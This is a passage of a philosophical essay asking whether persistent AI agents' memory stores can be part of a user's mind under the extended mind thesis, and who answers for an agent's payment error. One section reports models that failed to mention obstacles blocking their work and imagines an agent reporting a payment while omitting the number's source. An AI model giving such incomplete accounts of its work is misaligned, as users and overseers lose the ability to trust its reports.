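# Whether an AI agent can be part of a person's mind, and who answers for its errors

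## The extended mind thesis and how a persistent AI agent works

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body can be literal parts of that person's mind. Its supporters' standard example is a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published the best-known defence of the thesis in 1998.

A persistent AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that keeps records about its user between sessions and acts for them, such as by sending an email or paying a bill. After a year or two, a person may rely on it for addresses, appointments and tentative plans, much as someone else relies on a notebook. If the notebook can be part of a mind, perhaps the agent can too. Then it is no longer obvious that a mistake in the agent's records is somebody else's mistake.

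### Tetris and the parity principle

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with a person who looks at shapes on a computer screen and has to judge whether they would fit into sockets. She can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. A third, science-fiction option is a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does.

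Players of the video game Tetris do use such a button, and Clark and Chalmers cite figures on it from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with the button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, compared with about 1,000 to rotate it mentally. Kirsh and Maglio also give evidence that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to put it in position. They call this an epistemic action, which is an action that changes the world to make some thinking easier.

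The argument then compares the three cases. Turning the shape in imagination is plainly thinking, and turning it with the implant seems to be thinking too, since the implant does the same job inside the same head. The button has the same computational structure as the implant, but its machinery lies outside the skull. Treating the two differently for that reason would assume the answer, because the dispute is about whether thinking stops at the skull. So turning the shape with the button also counts as part of thinking. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds a Martian whose natural equipment includes the implant's machinery. He thinks we would not hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental.

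The parity principle comes from such cases. When a person uses some part of the world in a task, the process counts as part of her thinking if we would call it that without hesitation had it happened in her head. Clark describes this as a rule of thumb. It helps keep us from ruling out a process just because it happens outside the head.

One objection to the extended mind thesis is that a Tetris player leaves the console behind when she walks out of the room but takes her brain with her. Clark and Chalmers concede that this is partly right, but they think reliable access matters, not location. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt has it when he needs it. Even the brain is not always available, since people sleep and get drunk.

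### Inga and Otto

Nothing so far shows that a *mind* extends beyond the brain, since some processing could happen on the screen while beliefs, desires and experiences all depend on the brain alone. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge this, and in the second half of their article they try to show that one kind of mental state, belief, can extend. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this the more contentious part of their argument.

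Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. It seems clear that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, which is a belief that a person holds without currently having it in mind, such as a belief about where they live.

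Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. When he too hears about the exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that the notebook entry played the same role for him as a stored memory does for her.

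According to Clark, the most common reply is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe it was 53rd Street once he had read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that we could describe Inga the same way. She believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody describes Inga like that, because she ordinarily has no beliefs about her memory and simply uses it. If Otto uses his notebook in the same way, the extra step is unnecessary for him too.

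The case of Twin Otto shows how strong the claim is. He is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. According to Clark and Chalmers, the two men have different beliefs about where the museum is, although their brains do not differ. Clark and Chalmers argue that we *ought* to use the word "belief" in this way, because the wider notion identifies what explains the action in both cases. They do not claim that ordinary speakers already do.

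### The four conditions

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's relation to his notebook that they take to show clearly that the notebook is part of his mind. Other philosophers have since called these the trust-and-glue conditions.

1. The notebook is "a constant in Otto's life". Where the information in it would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is "directly available without difficulty".
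3. When Otto retrieves information from the notebook, he "automatically endorses it".
4. Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there "as a consequence of this endorsement".

Clark and Chalmers call the last condition, past endorsement, "arguable" as a criterion, because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. They have no such doubt about the other three. When Clark restated the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, he gave only three, leaving out past endorsement. He also specified that the person should treat what she retrieves as about as trustworthy as a clear memory, and should not usually scrutinize it as she would another person's opinion.

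Critics object that, without some limit on what counts as a belief, the extended mind thesis would imply that a person believes everything on Google. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers mentions one possible limit, which is to require that the person endorsed the information in the past. This requirement makes little practical difference for a notebook, whose owner normally writes the entries, but a great deal for a device that writes entries of its own.

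The conditions come in degrees. Clark and Chalmers think the word "belief" fits a case less well as it loses the features on the list, and that in the middle there may be no fact about whether it is a belief. They also think another person, such as a secretary, an accountant, or a waiter who knows what one likes to eat, could in principle hold some of one's beliefs. Clark ruled out mobile access to Google because people do not endorse its results automatically. But Record and Miller's *Taking iPhone Seriously* reports that Chalmers thinks his own iPhone meets the criteria and that Clark agrees. It is harder to say whether AI agents meet the criteria, partly because an agent combines several things.

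### Extended mind, extended cognition, embedded cognition

The Tetris case supports extended cognition, the claim that things outside the body can be parts of processes such as calculating, searching or remembering. The Otto case supports the extended mind thesis, which extends this claim to the states we ascribe to people in everyday life, above all beliefs. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, make roughly this distinction, between what cognitive science explains and what ordinary talk about people explains. One could accept extended cognition alone. Someone who does long multiplication on paper may be calculating partly on the paper, but it does not follow that the paper holds any of her beliefs.

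Embedded cognition is the rival to both. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, the philosopher Robert Rupert (2004) describes a version in which thinking depends heavily on outside props, often in unexpected ways, but happens inside the organism. His example is a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man's visual system could maintain a detailed picture of the room and search it for a match with a stored picture of the friend, but he only needs to look quickly for signs of life. The room's layout can spare his brain this work without being part of his thinking.

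In this disagreement, philosophers call something constitutive of a process if it is part of the process, and merely causal if it only influences it. Rupert warns against assuming that whatever influences a process is part of it. A historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. On the embedded view, Otto's notebook likewise only causes him to form a belief when he reads it. On the extended view, the entry is already part of his belief while the notebook is shut.

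Both descriptions fit Otto's walk to 53rd Street, so we can't tell which is correct by watching him. But the choice between them may affect how we should treat someone who tears a page out of his notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest at the end of their article that interfering with someone's surroundings could, in some cases, have the same moral significance as interfering with the person.

Chalmers has since narrowed the thesis. He uses Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit linked directly to her brain. Even firm opponents such as Rupert accept that her thinking extends into the circuit. Chalmers therefore now takes the controversial claim to be that a mind can extend to things the person deals with *through perception and action*. He credits the objection that prompted this change to Katalin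 Farkas's *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*. A present-day AI agent falls under the controversial claim because its user interacts with it by reading and typing, or by listening and speaking.

### What a persistent agent consists of

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary computer program that surrounds it. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes it as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The model keeps nothing between calls, and its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, do not change, so each prompt must include everything else that should affect the answer. The surrounding program, which the textbook calls the harness, makes up for this. It assembles prompts, processes answers, calls other programs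 and tracks the progress of a task.

The context window is the amount of text the model can process in one call, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *AgentMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, lists windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both older models. A larger window helps only up to a point, because models use material in the middle of the window less reliably. An agent therefore can't simply put years of a person's correspondence into the prompt.

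The harness therefore keeps a memory store, a set of files or a database outside the model. According to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), it usually holds user preferences, salient events, intermediate decisions and task constraints. Developers could instead train such facts into the model itself, which the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls internal memory, but van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications. An external store can also be moved between agents without moving the models. For example, the personal agent OpenClaw keeps its memory in Markdown files, a plain-text format, and its users can import the memory files of Codex and Claude Code, two coding agents from other companies.

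When a request arrives, the harness retrieves records by searching the store and copying a few entries into the prompt. A common method turns each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then picks the entries whose lists are closest to the request's. This requires an index in addition to the records. OpenClaw's command for resetting memory clears the index and similar derived data but leaves the memory files in place, so it doesn't erase what the agent has stored about the user.

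Tools are programs that the harness can run for the model, such as a search engine, a calendar or a web browser. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. Many applications connect to outside files and services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard from Anthropic.

A tool that reads a mailbox or moves money also needs authority from the user. Credentials are the passwords, keys and login sessions that open the user's accounts. Browser Use, an open-source tool that van Duijn and colleagues describe, manages cookies and session tokens, the data a website uses to recognise a visitor who has already logged in. The website may then be unable to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Permissions determine which accounts the agent may use and when it has to stop and ask. The textbook recommends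 that agents pause for human confirmation before high-stakes actions, such as financial transactions. Whether an agent does this depends on how the developer and the user have set it up.

### How an agent differs from a notebook

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, condenses the working of an agent into two formulas, here slightly simplified:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

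At each step t, the agent receives an input x, such as a message from the user. R reads the memory store M and returns the entries that seem relevant. The model π combines these with the input and the current goals g to produce an action a. The agent then receives feedback, o, from the world, and U updates M for the next step.

Otto fits the same scheme, but he does nearly all of it himself, including the reading, deciding and writing. In an agent, R, U and π are all software.

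In a well-designed system, Du explains, the writing operation U not only adds entries but also summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. It can also infer things the user never said. If she corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, the agent may store the general statement that she prefers the day before the month. This inference is probably right, and she would no doubt agree with it if she saw it, but the agent stored it without her agreement. The agent can also lose things she did say, because repeated summarising tends to drop rare details. Du gives the example of an instruction from the first day, never to call a company's main database directly, that has disappeared by the third round of compression.

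Someone or something has to decide what U keeps, and Du describes three arrangements: fixed rules from the developer, a model that manages the store through tool calls, and a model trained to manage it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses the term "agentic memory" for systems that give the agent control over its own memory operations. The user does not make the routine decisions under any of these arrangements, although she can often open and edit the files if she thinks of it.

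The agent also selects which records come up. Otto can leaf through his notebook and notice an entry on the facing page, but an agent's user sees what the model has written after retrieval has picked out a few records. The records most similar to a question are not always the most useful. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the error log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like her question.

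An AI agent can also act on a stored record without the person seeing it. A wrong address in Otto's notebook has no effect until he reads it and sets off, so he always sees the entry first. The agent's actions also affect what it stores next, and Du notes that one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

### Mira's payment

Mira, a hypothetical user, has used the same agent for two years. It stores her contacts, preferences and plans, and it pays her bills. She has connected it to her mailbox and bank account, and she lets it make ordinary payments without asking her each time, because the questions were a nuisance and it had always got things right.

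The agent goes through old correspondence and finds an email with an account number. It wrongly infers that the number belongs to a builder working on Mira's house and stores it under the builder's name. A few weeks later the builder sends a bill for 4,000 euros. The harness retrieves the entry, the model fills in the payment order, the bank accepts Mira's credentials, and the money goes to a stranger.

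The error came from a single inference that was stored as a record. Nobody broke into anything, and the tools worked as intended. Mira resembles Twin Otto, who also has one wrong line in a record he trusts. But Twin Otto wrote down 51st Street, read it and walked there himself, whereas Mira had neither written nor seen the account number and was doing something else when the agent used it. If the builder's accountant had called her that morning to check the number, she would have asked the agent and read out its answer without questioning it.

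## Do today's agents meet the conditions for being part of a mind?

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions with a notebook in mind. Mira's agent has three parts: the notes she told it to keep, the notes it made by inference, and the part that acts for her. Some of these might meet the conditions while others don't. Whether each part does depends a good deal on how the agent is built, and the developers of several widely used systems have published enough about theirs for us to check them against the conditions.

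### What current systems store, and what the user can see

According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of late October 2026), ChatGPT can personalise an answer using past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and connected apps such as Gmail. A saved memory is a single item that ChatGPT keeps because the user asked it to or because it might be useful later.

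In June 2026 OpenAI began to introduce a system that depends much less on such items. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that automatically goes through many conversations and composes an account of the user. The user can read and correct a summary of this account, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary is incomplete. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or taken from sources that it doesn't display individually. The list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may also be incomplete.

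Users of Claude can see more of what it remembers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory as separate topics during the conversation, whether or not the user asks, and users can read, edit or delete every topic on the settings page. In August 2026 the company extended the same memory to Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who discusses a conference agenda in a chat. When Cowork later draws up the budget, it already has the headcount, the city and the speakers.

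OpenClaw, the personal agent that keeps its memory in plain text files, has the memory that is easiest to inspect. Its model remembers only what the program saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state", according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. A file of long-term facts loads at the start of each session, and the agent can search dated daily notes when needed. A background process, which OpenClaw also calls dreaming, scores items from the daily notes and copies the ones that qualify into the long-term file.

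Deleting a fact from an agent's memory takes more work than tearing a page out of a notebook. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory made from a chat can remain after the user deletes that chat. To remove a fact completely, a ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any file or connected app that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but does not delete it from its source.

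### Constancy

Constancy depends partly on habit, and Mira asks her agent about nearly everything it might know. Constancy also requires that she can always reach the agent, which depends on other people.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). For those nineteen days, anyone whose agent ran on one of them had to switch to another model or do without. A server failure can also cut off access to a model for an hour, and a developer ends access permanently when it retires an old model.

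Still, the memory store sits outside the model, and another model can read it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe such a system, which they tested on one OpenAI model. They report that it works just as well on more recent ones, with no change to the stored information. If Mira's notes are what might count as part of her mind, losing a model is a bit like Otto losing his reading glasses. He can't read the address until he borrows another pair, but it would be odd to say that he had stopped believing it. Changing models matters more for the part of the agent that acts, because a different model may make different choices from the same notes.

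Nineteen days is also much longer than the gaps in sleep that Clark and Chalmers mention. But the length of the gap can't disqualify an agent by itself, because a patient who is unconscious for that long presumably keeps her beliefs.

Changes to the memory store do more damage than the loss of a model. In 2026 Anthropic moved users to a new memory system, and until 9 September it offered an export of the old memory to anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move. OpenAI switched from separate memory items to a summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on the company's user forum, one person who had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" found the change very disruptive. One complaint doesn't show how many people had trouble, and OpenAI lets some users switch back. But it does show that the entries someone relied on can stop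 working as they did even when the store remains in place.

Employers can also interrupt the connection. An organisation that pays for Claude can turn memory off for all its members, who then can't view or delete their own entries until the organisation turns it back on. If the organisation limits how long it keeps chats, memory entries that go that long without an update can be deleted too.

Agents' access to memory also has small gaps that a user may never notice, whereas Otto would know at once if he had left his notebook at home. Cowork has no access to Claude's memory when it runs on the user's own computer instead of in the cloud. OpenClaw allows one second for automatic recall of material about a project. If recall takes longer, the agent carries on without the material and the program logs the reason. This can happen several turns in a row when the memory store is busy.

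On an ordinary day, then, Mira's notes are about as constant as Otto's, but she lacks his control over whether they stay that way. Her part in approving any changes is a question about consent, which comes later.

### Access, and how retrieval works

Clark and Chalmers require that the information be available without difficulty. What that involves in practice is easiest to see in Digital Andy, the system that Smart, Clowes and Clark built to answer questions about Clark's own philosophy. They describe each step:

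1. They took the text of 58 works by Clark (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited volumes), which came to nearly 980,000 words.
2. They cut the text at paragraph boundaries into 7,931 chunks.
3. A program called an embedding model turned each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers. They stored the chunks and the numbers in an online database.
4. When someone asks a question, a separate program, the Digital Andy App, has the embedding model turn the question into 1,536 numbers too. The database then measures how far the question lies from the chunks.
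5. The App takes the 20 nearest chunks, places them in a prompt together with the question and an instruction to use them, and sends the prompt to the language model.

The distance between a question q and a chunk c is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers:

d(q, c) = (q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + … + (q₁₅₃₆ − c₁₅₃₆)²

Twenty chunks are about a quarter of one per cent of the 7,931 in the database. The model answers each question using only those chunks and what it learned in training.

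The size of the chunks can determine whether the system finds a fact. Smart and colleagues also tried cutting the works into 1,086 longer sections and returning the nearest five. When asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the version with paragraphs found a passage that mentions the cat, but the version with sections failed to recognise that Clark had one. Both databases covered the same works, but one mention of a cat has little effect on the 1,536 numbers that represent a long section.

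So Mira could tell her agent something, and the agent could store it accurately but fail to find it when she asks. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this is not rare. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that factual recall in the company's internal evaluations rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, which still leaves roughly one failure in six. It is hard to say how a person would score on a comparable test. Human memory also depends on cues, and someone who can't recall a name at dinner may remember it on the way home. Under the parity principle, it would be unfair to demand more of a store outside the head than of one inside it, so imperfect retrieval doesn't rule out the agent being part of Mira's mind.

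Digital Andy relies on an outside record much as Otto relies on his notebook, so Smart and colleagues ask whether the language model is itself an extended system. One difficulty they see is that the model still answered a number of the questions well when they switched retrieval off and only told it to impersonate Clark, probably because its training data included Clark's work. Otto's notebook, by contrast, contains information that his brain has lost.

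They don't think this overlap is fatal. Suppose Inga remembers where the museum is but looks it up in a notebook anyway. If Otto's use of a notebook counts as extended, hers should too, just as someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still do it on paper. The overlap would matter if the model ignored the retrieved text, but it doesn't seem to. In Clark's writing, the Dark Room Problem belongs to predictive processing, a theory of the brain. When asked about the problem, the model made that connection only with retrieval.

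The other difficulty is who starts the search. Otto goes to his notebook because he wants to visit the museum. In Digital Andy, the App accepts the question, searches the database, calls the language model and receives the answer. The model never searches the database itself, so one could as easily describe it as part of the App. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system. A footnote attributes that view to Smart, the lead author, and adds that the three authors don't all agree on how much the point matters.

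They also expect it to matter less for newer systems, in which the model decides when to search. OpenClaw now works this way, since its agent can call a search tool when it lacks a fact. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

All of this concerns the model's mind, if it has one. The objection reverses when the question is whether the notes belong to *Mira's* mind, because giving a model control over its own searches makes the model more like Otto but its user less like him. Mira starts the search herself, as Otto does, when she asks for her sister's address, but not when the agent looks up an account number to pay a bill.

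Smart and colleagues consider a helper, George, who fetches information from the notebook for Otto. They think Otto might still hold the beliefs if George acts at his request, or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he needs. Mira's standing permission to pay bills is somewhat similar. But George brings the information to Otto, who then acts on it, whereas nobody brought Mira the account number.

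### Automatic endorsement

Otto believes what he reads in his notebook without questioning it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think that a sensible user can't treat a language model this way. They cite research in which models stated a confidence of 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right, so a user can't tell from the stated confidence when an answer is wrong. If she checks the answers, she is treating them like another person's opinions, and the model fails the condition of automatic endorsement. It meets the condition only if she doesn't check, which would be unwise. They conclude that a language model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". They prefer to call such systems AI extenders, Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term for AI components of a person's thinking, because that idea doesn't require automatic endorsement.

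This is a dilemma for anyone who hopes both that agents will become parts of our minds and that we will use them carefully. It is a weaker argument that no agent is part of anyone's mind now, because the condition describes how a person treats a record, and a rash person can meet it. A later section covers experiments on how many users endorse AI output automatically.

Clark's condition is also less strict than the dilemma suggests, because it requires only that a person not *usually* scrutinise what she retrieves. People check even their clear memories when enough depends on them, for instance by looking up the time of a flight they feel sure about. Mira could accept her agent's answers about birthdays and restaurants without checking them and still confirm any payment over 500 euros. The condition would then hold for birthdays, at little risk to her.

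The dilemma would fade if agents earned as much trust as a good memory deserves. That is a reasonable hope when an agent returns a fact Mira dictated, word for word, but a more distant one when it describes its own work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

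An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. Suppose the builder's bill had no account number, and the agent took one from an old email. If the agent told Mira only that it had paid the builder 4,000 euros, she would have no particular reason to ask where the number came from. Otto's notebook can contain mistakes, but it doesn't run into problems that it could fail to report.

### Past endorsement

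Clark and Chalmers had doubts about this condition, and the verdict on much of an agent's memory depends on whether it stays.

Some features let the user write the stored information herself. In Google's Gemini, she can type a fact to be saved into a settings page, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session by loading files of instructions that the user writes and separate files of notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences, according to Anthropic's documentation. If Otto's entries meet the condition of past endorsement, so do the instructions the user wrote.

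The notes that a system writes for itself differ in how closely they reflect what the user has endorsed. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and Claude records this without being told to. She endorsed the fact by asserting it, although she never decided to have it recorded. A note that generalises from several corrections is further from her endorsement, because it states something she has perhaps never thought. A note taken from a document is further still. ChatGPT can use the contents of a connected mailbox, including, presumably, emails that the user has never opened. Mira's agent made its mistake this way. She had not seen the account number, so she can't have endorsed it.

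When a system notifies a user that it has saved something, she has arguably endorsed the entry if she reads the notice and lets the entry stand, but not if she has stopped reading notices. OpenAI says that ChatGPT notifies the user whenever it saves or updates a saved memory. Claude saves information on sensitive topics such as health only if she has turned that option on, and it shows a notice when it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that saving during a chat also removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent step that reminds the agent to save anything important, and the messages from that step never appear in the user's later turns.

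An agent may later rewrite an entry that the user dictated. In OpenAI's example of its background process, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Most people would want this update, but the user said only that she was going. If she cancelled the trip and told nobody, the store now contains a false statement about her past, derived from a true one about her plans. Applying past endorsement to such a store requires knowing who wrote each version of an entry. OpenClaw keeps records of where its memory files came from, and ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans.

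Users never consciously endorsed much of what current systems write in the background, so that material can't be part of their minds if past endorsement is required. If Clark was right to drop that requirement later, Mira's account number is at least as good a candidate as her sister's address.

Mira's agent has no rule that would have prevented this entry, but some designs do. Anthropic says Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even on request, and it designed Claude not to save anything from a chat that has used the customer's linked financial accounts.

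### Maintainability

If Otto's notebook meets the conditions today, it will probably still meet them next year, because only Otto changes it. An AI system can change after its user has come to rely on it. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) therefore adds a condition. The human must keep evaluating whether the outside part is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and must expel it if it is not. Without this, Oliveira argues, the conditions would apply only at the moment of coupling, and a system that became unreliable a week later would still qualify. Oliveira also argues that the AI must be subordinate to the human and have an off switch, and advises people not to couple themselves to such systems until they understand them better.

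Oliveira's proposal sometimes requires that humans *continually evaluate* the outside part, and sometimes only that they be *able* to determine whether it still qualifies. Continual evaluation is hard to reconcile with automatic endorsement. If Mira reviewed each entry whenever the agent used it, she would be scrutinising it in the way that Clark's condition rules out. The weaker requirement avoids this problem, because someone who could inspect her notes at any time, and does so once a month, can still trust them on other days.

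On this weaker reading, some developers' designs do better than others. OpenClaw's files and Claude's list of topics let a user see what there is to evaluate, and OpenClaw also keeps a diary where people can review what its background process has rewritten. ChatGPT's summary gives a user only part of what she would need. Seeing an entry isn't always enough, though. Mira could have opened the builder's entry and seen the wrong number without recognising it as wrong, because she would also have needed to know which email it came from.

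A reviewer asked Oliveira what happens if the AI does the maintenance. This already happens in a small way. Claude Code has a command that makes Claude check a user's instruction files for outdated or conflicting passages and propose corrections. Claude changes nothing until the user agrees, but it draws up the list of problems that the user decides on.

A more basic problem is that brains would fail the test. People can't inspect their memories one by one and remove the unreliable ones, and a person's false memory of her childhood is still her memory. By the parity principle, we shouldn't require an external record to pass a test that an internal one fails. Maintainability makes better sense as advice about which systems to rely on than as a condition for being part of a mind. The advice is sound, and it also matters when assigning blame, because a person who could have inspected her agent's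 notes but never did is in a different position from someone who couldn't.

### The acting part, and the result for Mira

All these conditions concern information that somebody retrieves and accepts. A payment isn't information, so the conditions have to be extended somewhat to cover the part of the agent that makes payments. Mira gave the agent permission in advance to pay ordinary bills. That is a kind of endorsement, but she was endorsing a policy and could not have had this payment to this account in mind.

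Her notes also don't control the acting part the way Otto's notebook guides Otto. Suppose she dictates an instruction to ask her before paying any new account. The harness may put the note in the prompt, and the model will often comply. But OpenClaw warns users that memory "does not enforce policy"; they need approval settings for that. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code's instruction files as context that the model takes into account, and cautions that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

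Clark and Chalmers wanted to call Otto's notebook entry a belief because it explains what he does. When Mira asks for her sister's address and drives there, her note explains the trip just as well. When the agent pays a bill, any explanation must also include how a language model interpreted the notes. Her dictated notes are therefore strong candidates for parts of her mind, at least when she acts on them herself. The inferred notes are candidates only if past endorsement is not required. These conditions give little support for saying that the part of the agent that acts belongs to her mind.

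| Condition | Notes Mira dictated (her sister's address) | Notes the agent inferred (the builder's account number) | The acting part (paying the builder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Met on most days. Another model can read the same notes. | Met to the same extent, unless a background process rewrites the entry. | Doubtful. A replacement model may act differently. |
| Access | Met when she asks and the search finds the entry. | Met for the agent. Met for Mira only if she thinks to ask or look. | Hardly applies, since she retrieves nothing. |
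| Automatic endorsement | Met, and at little risk, because she supplied the fact. | Met only in the sense that she would have accepted the number if she had asked. | Not met. She never saw this payment before it went out. |
| Past endorsement | Met, unless a later revision changed the content. | Not met. | Not met for this payment. She approved ordinary payments in general. |
| Maintainability (Oliveira) | Met if she can open the notes. She would spot a mistake. | Partly met. She could find the entry but would not know that it was wrong. | Partly met. She can switch the agent off, but that does not bring back the money. |

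## Objections to the extended mind and how they apply to agents

Even if Mira's dictated notes meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, they may not be part of her mind. Many philosophers think a notebook could meet every condition without being part of anyone's mind. These critics were mostly considering notebooks and other simple tools, and an agent differs from a notebook in ways that weaken some of their arguments and strengthen others.

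### Coupling and parthood

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thought two and two made four because it was coupled to a mathematician. The argument behind the joke runs as follows:

1. Otto is coupled to his notebook. He always has it, uses it a lot and trusts it.
2. One thing can be coupled to another without being part of it. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.
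3. So the coupling does not show that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for inferring that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to that mind. Their objection removes one reason for thinking that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, but it doesn't show that the notebook isn't part of it.

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that it would be just as silly as the joke to say that a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought it saw a spiral because it was coupled to the monkey. Yet the neuron is part of the system with which the monkey thinks, so a part of a mind doesn't have to think by itself. The conditions of trust and easy access are meant to determine when something belongs to a larger thinking system. Clark also doubts that anything except some kind of coupling could determine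 which system a part belongs to. Chalmers adds that the original argument rested on the parity principle, not on coupling.

This seems a fair answer on Otto's behalf. But the fallacy is easier to commit with agents, because an agent and its user exchange messages all day, and so much interaction can look like evidence that they form one mind. Interaction alone isn't enough, since Mira also exchanges messages all day with her sister without the two of them forming one mind.

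### Content that does not depend on convention

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on what kind of process goes on in it. They concede that psychology has no established account of what makes a process cognitive, and Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can give one at present. But they do propose one necessary condition:

1. A process is cognitive only if it involves some underived content, which is meaning that does not depend on convention.
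2. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do only because of the conventions of English.
3. So nothing that goes on in the notebook is cognitive.

A community could agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but it could not give a particular pattern of firing neurons that meaning by agreement, because nobody can pick out the pattern in advance.

Clark answers by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their brains and read them later. The words on those pages have conventional meanings, but we would surely count the stored pictures as part of the Martians' memory. He thinks it is enough that a record can feed into processes that have underived content, as Otto's notebook does whenever he reads it. Chalmers suggests that even ordinary memories derive their content from their relations to conscious states.

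An agent's memory store is in the same position as the notebook, because it also holds sentences in English or another language, whether on disk or on paper. The language model is harder to classify, because no convention assigns a meaning to the long lists of numbers it passes from one stage of its calculation to the next. Those numbers are a product of training. Engineers can read every one of them, which nobody can do with a brain, but they have to find out by experiment what a given pattern stands for.

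One might object that any meaning in the model must come from our conventions, because it learned from human writing. Adams and Aizawa have answered a similar objection from Clark, who pointed out that people can reason with mental images of overlapping circles, which stand for overlapping sets only by convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention is part of how people came to have the image, but doesn't give the image its content. Similarly, nobody would have mental images of cars if cars hadn't been invented, but no convention makes such an image mean a car. By the same reasoning, a model's internal states could come from English text without getting their meaning from the conventions of English.

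This doesn't show that the model's states have underived content, since random numbers don't depend on convention either, and they mean nothing. Adams and Aizawa appeal to theories such as Jerry Fodor's, in which a state gets its meaning from the right causal relations to the thing it is about. It remains disputable whether a model trained on text has such relations to builders or only to the word "builder".

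They also argued that brains and devices process information on different principles. As evidence, they said that brains handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and enable people to drive, while phones, personal computers and DVD players do not. Computers now do all three, so these abilities are no longer evidence of different principles. The principles may still differ, since a machine could hold a conversation by very different means from a person's.

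So the objection is weaker against language models than against notebooks, but that does little to show that the agent is part of *Mira's* mind. Underived content in the model would suggest that the model thinks, but would leave open whether its thinking is hers. Her dictated notes were the strongest candidates, and they get their meaning from convention just as Otto's do. Clark's reply works for them when she reads them. But no person read anything when the agent paid the builder's bill, so the reply works for that entry only if the model's own states have underived content.

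### Embedded cognition as the cheaper explanation

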